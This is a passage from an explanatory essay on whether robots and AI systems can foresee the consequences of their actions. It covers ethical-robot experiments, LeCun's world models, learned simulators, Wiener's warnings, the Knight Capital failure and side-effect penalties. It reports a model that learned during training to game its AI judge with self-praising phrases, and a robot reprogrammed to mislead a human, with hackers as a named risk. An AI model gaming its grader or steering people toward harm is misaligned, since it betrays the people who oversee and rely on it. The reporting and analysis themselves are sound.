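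The third trial added another proxy, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two proxies 16 times and both 3 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In the other 14 runs, both proxies reached the hole.

A dithered in many of the runs. Winfield describes one in which A could easily have reached H2 but saved neither proxy. A dithers because the engine starts afresh every half second, with no memory of its last decision. When H and H2 are in equal danger, a tiny difference can favour one of them in one round and the other in the next, so A turns back and forth until it is too late to help either. A did better when chance broke the tie, for instance when one proxy had started slightly earlier and the engine detected the danger to it first. After saving that one, A sometimes had time to save the other.

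The dithering also shows a gap in the robot's model of itself. Each simulation follows an action for 10 seconds, but A may abandon that action after half a second. The simulated A apparently runs a copy of the controller but not of the engine, because a simulated engine would need its own simulator, which would contain another engine, and so on.

The memoryless restarts also kept errors from building up, because each simulation began from the tracked positions. The engine modelled H as moving in a straight line, which it didn't quite do, and the simulated robots never behaved exactly like the real ones. Winfield and his co-authors could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering convenience. This is reasonable if the rule ranks one victim above another. But a rule that A should finish whichever rescue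 it has begun would not rank them, and it would probably have prevented much of the dithering.

Vanderelst and Winfield later tested the method on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. In four experiments, one of two locations could be dangerous, and the proxy human could order the robot aloud to go to either. They report that the robot was able to keep the proxy from harm in these simple tests.

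### What the designers still had to supply

The 2014 robot relied heavily on external equipment. A camera system tracked everything in the arena and supplied A with the positions of the hole and H. The simulator ran on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over Wi-Fi. Winfield says the simulator is "logically" inside the robot, and the processor's location hardly matters for a proof of principle. The tracking matters more, because a robot in a real street would have to find the hole and the pedestrian with its own sensors, and it can't simulate a hole it hasn't detected.

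The engine also simulated only one action ahead. A could compare 30 moves, but not plans such as moving a barrier and then going to the person. Testing every pair of five-second actions would take 900 simulations of 10 seconds each. At 600 times real time, these would take 15 seconds, by which time H would be in the hole. This is the growth of search that Dreyfus complained about, and it is already a problem for two-step plans.

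More realistic simulation also takes more computing time. The e-pucks were easy to simulate because they are simple machines on a flat floor. Winfield mentions a humanoid called ECCE-Robot, whose internal model ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, simulating the next 10 seconds takes 40 seconds, and 30 such simulations take 20 minutes. Faster computers help, but designers still have to decide how much detail they can leave out.

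Vanderelst and Winfield propose two ways to reduce the amount of simulation a robot must do. One is to test fewer actions. They cite research in which human behaviour best fitted a model where people weigh only two or three alternative strategies at a time. The other is to simulate a whole goal or task, such as delivering a package to room 221, by translating it into the movements it involves. This would let a robot look further ahead than its next movement, though someone would still have to supply a model of the corridor and the people in it.

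The hardest limit is that Winfield and his co-authors programmed the contents of the simulated world in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its environment, as they acknowledge. Their simulator avoids the mistake of Dennett's first robot because it works out indirect effects without specific instructions to look for them. It also avoids the second robot's endless deductions because it contains very few objects and its evaluator checks for only a few kinds of danger. But it needs so little computation because people had already decided that holes and collisions matter and that wall colours don't. If H had been about to roll into a puddle and short-circuit, nothing in A's simulation would have led it to intervene.

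Vanderelst and Winfield have a partial answer. They concede that modelling the human may be the hardest part of the design, but argue that the model only has to be as complex as the robot's job. A robotic shopping assistant needs to predict when a customer would welcome an approach, and a nursing robot that lifts patients needs to estimate whether the lift is comfortable. Other researchers had already built both. Their argument is convincing for robots that do one job in one kind of place, but much less so for a general household robot, whose designers would need to anticipate most of what can go wrong in a home or use a model that learns from data.

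### The same predictions with a different aim

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield went on to show that little of the ethical robot's good behaviour came from its foresight. Their experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots stood in an arena with two large buttons on the floor, only one of them correct. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct and began walking towards one of them. The other robot, the assistant, knew which was correct.

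About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. To predict the results, it inferred the human's intention from their direction of movement, then extrapolated both paths. It assumed that the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, and that the human would go to any button the assistant pointed at.

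The assistant then scored each predicted result by how far the human would end up from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance from the wrong button in metres, and *q* is the desirability of the result. *q* is about 0.08 if the human ends up on the wrong button and above 0.99 if the human ends up a metre away from it. The assistant chose the action with the highest score if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. When the human walked towards the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one, and the human changed course. The assistant did nothing when the human was already heading for the right button.

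Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the program. In the competitive version, the assistant applied the formula to its own final position and ignored the human's. It walked to the correct button and got in the human's way if the human was going there too. In the aggressive version, the assistant used the negative of the human's score. When the human headed for the correct button, the assistant pointed to the wrong one, and the human followed the advice. When the human was already making a mistake, the assistant did nothing. It never went to the correct button itself, because doing so did not raise its score.

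The assistant predicted results in the same way in all three versions. A minus sign reversed the robot's behaviour, an outcome Vanderelst and Winfield call "hardly surprising". The experiment matters because it shows clearly that a robot has to know what would harm someone in order to protect them, and that this knowledge also equips it to cause the harm. Better predictions would make it more effective at both protecting and harming people.

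Vanderelst and Winfield consider who might change a robot's ethical rules. A manufacturer might do it to exploit customers, though the damage to its reputation if caught would be a deterrent. A user or technician might choose bad settings, which designers can prevent by making the rules impossible to adjust. They are most concerned about a hacker altering the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would requiring each car to check its rules against a secure server and switch off its ethical layer if the check failed, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. Hackers can also attack cars without ethical rules, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that such cars are much harder to turn into weapons because no small set of rules governs their behaviour.

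In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. He had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. He expressed the same doubt in the title of his 2025 talk, in which he said that no ethical robots yet existed outside research and that none seemed likely for some years.

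As an alternative, Winfield (2018) recommends robots that are *implicitly* ethical, a term from the philosopher James Moor. Designers make such a robot unlikely to do harm without giving it any ethical rules to reason with. Winfield's example of an implicitly ethical object is the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal.

Leaving out the ethical rule would not remove all the risk, though. A consequence engine that only keeps a robot from bumping into people still predicts where they will be and scores collisions, so a hacker who reversed that score could presumably make the robot aim for them. To remove this danger, designers would have to leave out the predictions about people too, but then the robot could not foresee someone walking into a hole.

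## The case that language models lack foresight and learned world models would supply it

The simulator in Winfield's robot contained only what its designers had put into it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that machines should learn the simulator, mostly by watching the world. He argues that large language models cannot provide one. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, which in his view gives it a poor grasp of what actions do in the physical world. He concludes that a machine built on such a model could not plan well there or be reliably safe.

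LeCun published the argument in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI Labs builds what it calls action-conditioned world models, whose predictions depend on the action a machine is considering. The company expects these models to let agents predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly.

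### Why text might not be enough

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, notes that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. A human learner already knows enough about moving objects to predict the skid, and slows down the first time. LeCun argues that people and animals gain this kind of knowledge by acquiring world models in infancy, largely by observation. He describes common sense as a collection of such models, which an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

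Much of this knowledge has never been written down, so LeCun expects language models to have only a shallow grasp of it. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text on the internet, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun also has a more technical objection. A language model expresses uncertainty by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) carried these remarks from The Korea Herald.

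In his 2022 paper, he also objected that language models cannot search for the best course of action, and that giving one a goal while it runs is "essentially impossible". The second objection now looks wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes today's agents as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools it selects and feeds back the results. A user gives such an agent a goal by typing it. Whether the agent then compares possible futures is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

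Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* repeats another well-known argument, that a language model's errors accumulate exponentially because it produces one token at a time. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of sending the answer off course for good. The chance of still being on course after *n* tokens is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. But language models often write correct programs longer than 1,000 tokens, so the assumptions must be wrong. A model can correct an earlier mistake, and an agent that runs its program and reads the error message gets new information from outside. LeCun's own design also predicts one step at a time, so it has to deal with accumulating errors.

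In Seoul, Yann LeCun pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with many chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). A lack of world models would explain this, but so would clumsy hands, a poor sense of touch or a shortage of robot training data.

### The parts of LeCun's design

LeCun's proposed machine has six modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. An actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The machine is designed to keep this number low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

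The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers wire in. For a robot, it might be high near extreme heat or when the battery is low, and LeCun suggests it could also make human pain unpleasant to the robot. TC comes from a critic, a module that learns from experience to estimate later intrinsic costs, so the machine can account for events beyond the end of its rollout. If a mopping robot's rollout ends with a weak battery far from the charger, the critic can give that state a high cost even though the battery hasn't run out.

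The machine can act in two ways. In Mode 2 it plans with the world model, which takes a lot of computation and can serve only one task at a time. In Mode 1 it goes straight from the perceived state to an action. The machine can train Mode 1 to copy the results of Mode 2 planning, as a person turns a deliberate skill into a habit. It then acts without predicting anything first, like the mopping robot that avoids buckets out of habit.

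In slides from a talk, LeCun (2023) called such machines "objective-driven AI". He argues that they would be safe because their behaviour follows from a cost function that engineers have designed. He wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that learning cannot make the machine drift towards bad behaviour. In Seoul, he similarly said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed flaws in existing protections that better architecture and engineering could fix.

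Even a cost function that can't be changed may measure the wrong thing. In Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game, changing one line of the scoring rule made a helpful robot harmful. A robot that finds human pain unpleasant needs some way to detect pain, and it could detect less of it by staying away from people who are hurt. LeCun's design has an advantage over a language model, whose tendencies are spread across billions of numbers, because it gives engineers a definite place to put safety rules. But engineers still have to work out what those rules should be.

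### One planning cycle

Mode 2 is a form of *model-predictive control*, engineers' name for decades for planning with rollouts and replanning after each action. LeCun notes that in his version, unlike the classical one, the machine learns the world model and the cost.

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a cup, and a wine glass stands in the way. The cycle runs as follows.

1. The robot takes a camera image and estimates the state *s*₀, including the positions of its hand, the cup and the glass.
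2. It proposes a set of action sequences, each consisting of, say, three small movements.
3. It rolls out each sequence. The world model predicts *s*₁ from *s*₀ and the first movement, *s*₂ from *s*₁ and the second, and *s*₃ from *s*₂ and the third.
4. It adds up the cost of the predicted states. The cost might be the distance left to the cup in centimetres, plus 50 if the glass falls. If the straight route ends at the cup but knocks over the glass, and a detour to the left ends 2 centimetres short, the detour wins.
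5. It improves the best sequences and scores them again. One way is to sample new sequences close to the best ones so far.
6. It carries out the first movement of the winning sequence and discards the rest.
7. It takes a new image and starts again. If the hand moved 4 centimetres when the model predicted 5, the next plan starts from the true position.

LeCun prefers to use calculus for the fifth step. Because all his modules are differentiable, the machine can calculate how a slight change in any movement would alter the total cost, then adjust every movement to lower that cost. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing movements blindly. It works badly when the cost jumps suddenly, such as when the glass tips over, and LeCun allows for other search methods in those cases.

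Winfield's consequence engine ran a similar cycle, but with a single action in each simulation and with physics that people had written.

### Predicting abstract states

The obvious way to learn a world model is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, but LeCun thinks this wastes most of the network's capacity. In a film of a street, the network would have to predict how every leaf will move, which is impossible and of no use to a driver. When a video could continue in several ways, the network may also produce a blurred average of them.

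His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor takes the representation of the present frame, and any action, and predicts the representation of a later frame. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's representation of the later frame. The system never has to draw the leaves, and the encoder can omit them if they are unpredictable.

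The encoder could also produce the same numbers for every frame, a failure researchers call collapse. Every prediction would then be perfect, but the representation would be useless. LeCun proposes to prevent this by training the encoder to keep as much information as it can while keeping its output predictable. He also adds an input that the machine can vary to predict several possible futures, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at one setting and waiting at another.

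Leaving things out brings back the problem that Dennett's robots had with relevance. LeCun writes that only a small part of the perceived state matters for a given task, and that the configurator should make the perception module extract that part. A configurator that did this well would have the mopping robot represent tiles and dirt, but might leave out the resident who is about to walk in, because she is not part of the task. This arrangement is most likely to miss consequences that fall outside the task. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and does not specify how it would work. Training on a very wide range of video might produce representations that include people whatever the task, but the design does not guarantee this.

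### A robot arm that plans with a learned model

The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, released in June 2025. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arms' movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the representation of the scene will change if the arm makes a given movement.

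The team installed the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They gave the robot a photograph of the desired result. The robot sampled movements, predicted the representation that each would produce, and measured how far each prediction was from the photograph's representation. After ten rounds of sampling closer to the best candidates, it made the best movement, took a new image and repeated the process.

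The arm reached a given position in every trial. Averaged over the two laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot controller that outputs movements without predicting their results, placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. With only ten trials per task in each laboratory, differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but the gap between the arm's results and Octo's is too large to be chance.

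The team also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts the video frames themselves. Choosing one movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC tested ten times as many candidates. The arm never completed the pick-and-place task with Cosmos. These results support LeCun's claim that abstract predictions take less computation and are more useful for planning, but the team was comparing its own system with somebody else's.

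In these comparisons the planner looked only one movement ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so people had done the longer-range planning. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. Even at 16 seconds per movement, it is too slow for a kitchen with people in it.

Using a photograph of the whole scene as the goal also penalizes some side effects. If a wine glass falls over in view of the camera, the result differs from the photograph, and the size of the penalty depends on how prominently the encoder represents the glass. Damage outside the picture is not penalized.

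Few tests measure this ability, which makes it difficult to compare robots on it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, reviewed 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots and found that only 5 explicitly assess whether a system anticipates the effects of its actions. Most explicit scoring measures how well a system carries out its actions. Chen and colleagues also list "limited simulatability" among the difficulties that set physical action apart from work on a computer.

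### Why long rollouts go wrong

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so the model's mistakes feed into one another. Suppose each step adds a fresh error *e* and multiplies the error already present by 1.1. After *n* steps the total is

E = e × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

This is about 16*e* after 10 steps and about 1,160*e* after 50. If *e* is a millimetre, the predicted hand position is off by about 1.6 centimetres after 10 steps and more than a metre after 50.

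The size of the total error depends mostly on the multiplier. If the multiplier is exactly 1, the errors add up to 50*e* after 50 steps. If it is 0.9, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 10*e*. A marble rolling into a bowl is an example of the second case, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it started. A marble balanced on an upturned bowl has a multiplier well above 1, so even a very good model's predictions will soon be wrong.

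Replanning keeps such errors from building up as the robot acts. The robot measures the true state after each movement, so only the error from the latest step remains. The later part of a rollout can be quite inaccurate, as long as the rollouts still rank the possible first movements correctly.

But replanning doesn't help when the first move makes a distant consequence unavoidable. If a self-locking door will cut a robot off from its charger, the robot has to foresee this before it goes through, and it must rely on the full 50-step rollout to do so.

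Abstract states can help in two ways. First, they can leave out details that the model would quickly get wrong. A model that tracks each drop of spilled water soon fails, while one that only represents the floor as wet may stay correct for an hour. Second, they can cover more time in each step. Suppose one large step replaces ten small ones and adds an error of 5*e*. Ten small steps multiply an existing error by about 2.6. If a large step does the same, five large steps give a total error of about 365*e*, a third of the earlier figure. If the coarser description also lowered the multiplier to 1.1 per large step, the total would be about 31*e*.

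LeCun proposes a hierarchy of JEPAs in which upper levels make rough predictions far ahead and lower levels make precise predictions over short periods. In 2022 he described planning with such a hierarchy as largely unsolved. V-JEPA 2-AC did not solve this problem, since it has only one level and relies on photographs of intermediate stages.

### Language models that predict the next observation

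LeCun's critics can reply that predicting text and predicting the results of actions are sometimes the same task. When an agent types a command into a computer terminal, the result comes back as text, so a language model that predicts this text accurately has predicted what the command does.

The Qwen Team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained two models to predict what an agent will observe after its next action, given everything that has happened so far. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven settings: terminals, software engineering, web search, calls to external tools, web pages, Android phones and desktop computers. For the last three, the models receive a written description of the screen instead of an image. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to infer from the size of the data that the computer will run out of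 memory, then produce the error message.

The team trained the models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, then on examples of explicit reasoning about the next state, and finally with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to inflate its score from the language model acting as judge by adding phrases that praised its own predictions, such as a remark that the operation had completed successfully. The team countered this partly by checking some predictions with ordinary code.

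To test the result, the team compared 2,170 predictions with what real systems had returned, and a language model graded each on accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. The ranking matters little because the lead is tiny and the team designed the test itself. The model the team started from is a more informative comparison. It scored 54.74 without this special training, so most of the ability was already there.

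Some of the improvement carried over between settings. After reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, a smaller model's terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its web search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Learning only the format of terminal output would not have improved its web search score, so the model seems to have learned something more general about how a system responds to actions.

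The scores are still far from perfect. No model scored above 38 on web search, where the right answer depends on what is on the internet at that moment, and factual accuracy was the weakest quality throughout. The test also gives the model the true history before each prediction, so it measures single steps, not how quickly errors would grow if the model continued from its own predictions. The team did use the model that way for training, having it simulate 4,000 working environments in which another agent practised for up to 50 turns. The agent's score on a separate test of everyday computer work then rose from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the score did not improve.

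In that experiment, the agent learned from simulated consequences during training, then acted without consulting the simulator. It gained habits that improved its behaviour, but not necessarily foresight. An agent could also query such a simulator before each action, though it might not use the answers well.

LeCun can accept these results, since he grants that prediction works for code. They count against the broad claim that a system trained on text cannot predict what its actions do, but not against the narrower claim that it cannot do so in the physical world. A terminal returns discrete symbols, and the same command nearly always produces the same output. When a robot steps on a wet floor, the effects are continuous and can vary even if it repeats the same movement.

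### World models inside ordinary language models

Researchers also dispute whether a language model forms a world model without being trained to. One argument that it must is a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalize over a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a model of its environment. The Qwen Team cites this result in support of its approach. The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. It applies to agents that succeed at goals requiring many steps, while an agent that pursues only immediate results may not need a world model. The proof also does not show that any existing language model is general enough to meet its conditions.

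Experiments on small models have given mixed evidence. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to make legal moves almost always. The researchers could read the positions of the discs from the numbers inside the network. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This showed that the model was using its internal board to make predictions, which a correlation alone would not have shown.

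In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The models produced valid directions nearly every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, so that the models had to find detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

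Othello has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and the model was trained on millions of games. A city is much less regular, and a model can learn to give good directions along common routes without getting the whole map right. The large models in the Qwen Team's test were trained on far more varied data than either of these models, so neither result transfers to them directly. Still, the taxi experiment shows that success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a sound world model. Foresight is most useful when an agent considers something it has rarely or never done, and an error in its world model that never mattered before can then lead it to choose wrongly.

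## The case that short-sighted machines are dangerous

A machine that cannot foresee the results of its actions does little harm if it works slowly and someone who can stop it is watching. Norbert Wiener, a co-author of the 1943 essay on purpose and prediction, doubted that people would be able to supervise machines this way for long. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a learning machine could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen purpose before anyone understood what it was doing. Even a machine that isn't hostile can cause such damage if neither it nor its operator foresees the harm in time.

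### Wiener's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning machine develops strategies that its makers did not foresee.
2. It acts faster than people can understand what it is doing.
3. It pursues the purpose that people put into it, even where they meant something else.
4. Harm that the stated purpose does not cover can therefore arrive before anyone knows to intervene.

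Wiener's example of a learning machine was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each legal move by weighing factors such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. It then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to favour the positions that had mostly led to wins. In *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, Wiener gives the example of weights of 9:4:4 that might become 10:3:2. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel. It could not use a factor missing from its list, but it found ways to win that Samuel had not worked out.

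Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they have to understand it soon enough to act. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even with perfect brakes. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the brain gets no information about the body's position. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to press it.

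Wiener illustrated the gap between stated and intended purposes with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and that a machine would carry out its instructions the same way.

Wiener applied this to nuclear war, where he expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The designers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Such a machine could plan many moves ahead and still be short-sighted in the sense that concerned Wiener, because the loss lies "outside the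 frame of the strategy of the game".

His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy only 60,000. After six months, about 7.2 million bottles are left over. An owner who checked the warehouse every week would have found the problem when the surplus was only 280,000 bottles.

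Both the factory and its owner lack foresight. The factory's program accounts for bottles but not customers, and the owner set a target without asking what would happen if demand fell. A sales forecast alone would not prevent the loss, because the target does not penalize unsold bottles. The owner could instead have the factory stop whenever the warehouse was full, which requires no foresight from the machine. Wiener's argument therefore shows that someone, though not necessarily the machine, has to foresee the harm or at least notice it early, and be able to act on that knowledge. Wiener gave most of this responsibility to people. If they cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

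### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

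Samuel's checkers program changed its weights only because he had written a procedure for changing them, and it had no wish to win. In his view, if a machine does something harmful, attention should turn to the people who gave it the wrong instructions and can correct those instructions. He thought fear of the machines was misplaced, given what they could do for people. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as an attempt to hand over problems that ought in justice to be left to machines.

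His reply weakens one part of Wiener's paper. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. He thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, and suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had purposes of their own, and if a machine has none, the comparison is misleading.

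The argument about the bottle factory still holds, because the factory can bankrupt its owner without having a will. The argument is even compatible with Samuel's idea of "subsidiary" intentions, since whoever writes down the rules of chess has in one sense specified every possible game without foreseeing any particular one. Wiener used Samuel's own checkers program to make this point. If Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he should have had no difficulty defeating it, yet for a time it beat him fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with a little more instruction he was able to win again. He was right that everything the program did came from his instructions, but to show that such a program is safe, he would also have needed to know what those instructions would lead to.

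Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener denied that machines had an independent will and saw the danger as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel could have accepted that description, but he thought that Wiener later became almost paranoid about automation, and that by 1981 events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against a forecast that disaster is near than against a conditional warning about machines that people cannot interrupt.

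### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program with no foresight and, as far as anyone knows, no purpose except to pass on orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure and described it in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

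The program took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and filled each one by sending smaller child orders to the market. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the computers. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

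In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg sent child orders endlessly. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were filled, but did not pass this on.

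In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It ultimately lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

People at Knight had some of the information they needed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but the e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the position exceeded it. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

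The Knight case supports what Wiener said about speed and about people understanding too late. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case does not test what Wiener said about learning, because Knight's program learned nothing, unlike the AI agents involved in incidents in 2025 and 2026. Nor did the program take a stated purpose too literally. Knight's own people had put in every line of the faulty code, so Samuel's description fits the program well, but it still did harm before they understood it.

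Knight could have prevented the loss without giving the program any foresight. The SEC order mentions two possible safeguards, a second technician to check the installation and a control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. An automatic stop at a fixed limit would have contained the damage. Such measures work well when designers know which quantity to limit. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in a live market. According to the SEC, Knight responded with changes to prevent that exact problem and did not consider more broadly how its systems might send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

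### Penalizing side effects

A household robot can cause many more kinds of damage than an order router, and its designers cannot set a limit for each. Dario Amodei and colleagues described this problem in 2016, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from their description. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings implicitly gives no weight to anything else, so a system that maximizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain in its task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes avoiding such side effects as a version of the frame problem.

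Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action for changing how well the robot could pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The designer doesn't need to know which goal the robot should have had. An action that leaves most goals achievable will probably leave that one achievable too, so the designer can still correct the robot later.

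The robot maximizes its ordinary reward *R* minus a penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The designer supplies other goals, called auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the robot could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, and the vertical bars mean that gains and losses count equally. Dividing by the scale turns the change into a proportion. The weight λ (lambda) determines how cautious the robot is.

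Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands in its direct path. There are two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and keeping the floor clear, and a robot that does nothing could collect 5 from each, so the scale is 10. Going straight across breaks the vase and covers the floor in shards, which reduces the two values to 0 and 2. They change by 8 in total, or 0.8 after scaling. A detour leaves the robot slightly further from both goals, reducing each value to 4.5, so the scaled change is 0.1. Going straight earns a reward of 1, and the slower detour earns 0.9. With λ at 0.5, and each route treated as a single action, the scores are:

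Straight: 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Detour: 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85

The robot takes the detour. If λ were below about 0.14, it would go straight across and break the vase. If λ were above 9, even the detour would score less than doing nothing, and the robot would stay where it was.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be as well chosen as the ones about the vase and the floor in this example. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and his co-authors normally used 30 randomly generated goals, but found that as few as five were enough. In the larger environments of the 2020 study, a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. This is probably because an action that closes off many future states is bad for most goals, so their values are correlated.

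### What the penalty has to predict

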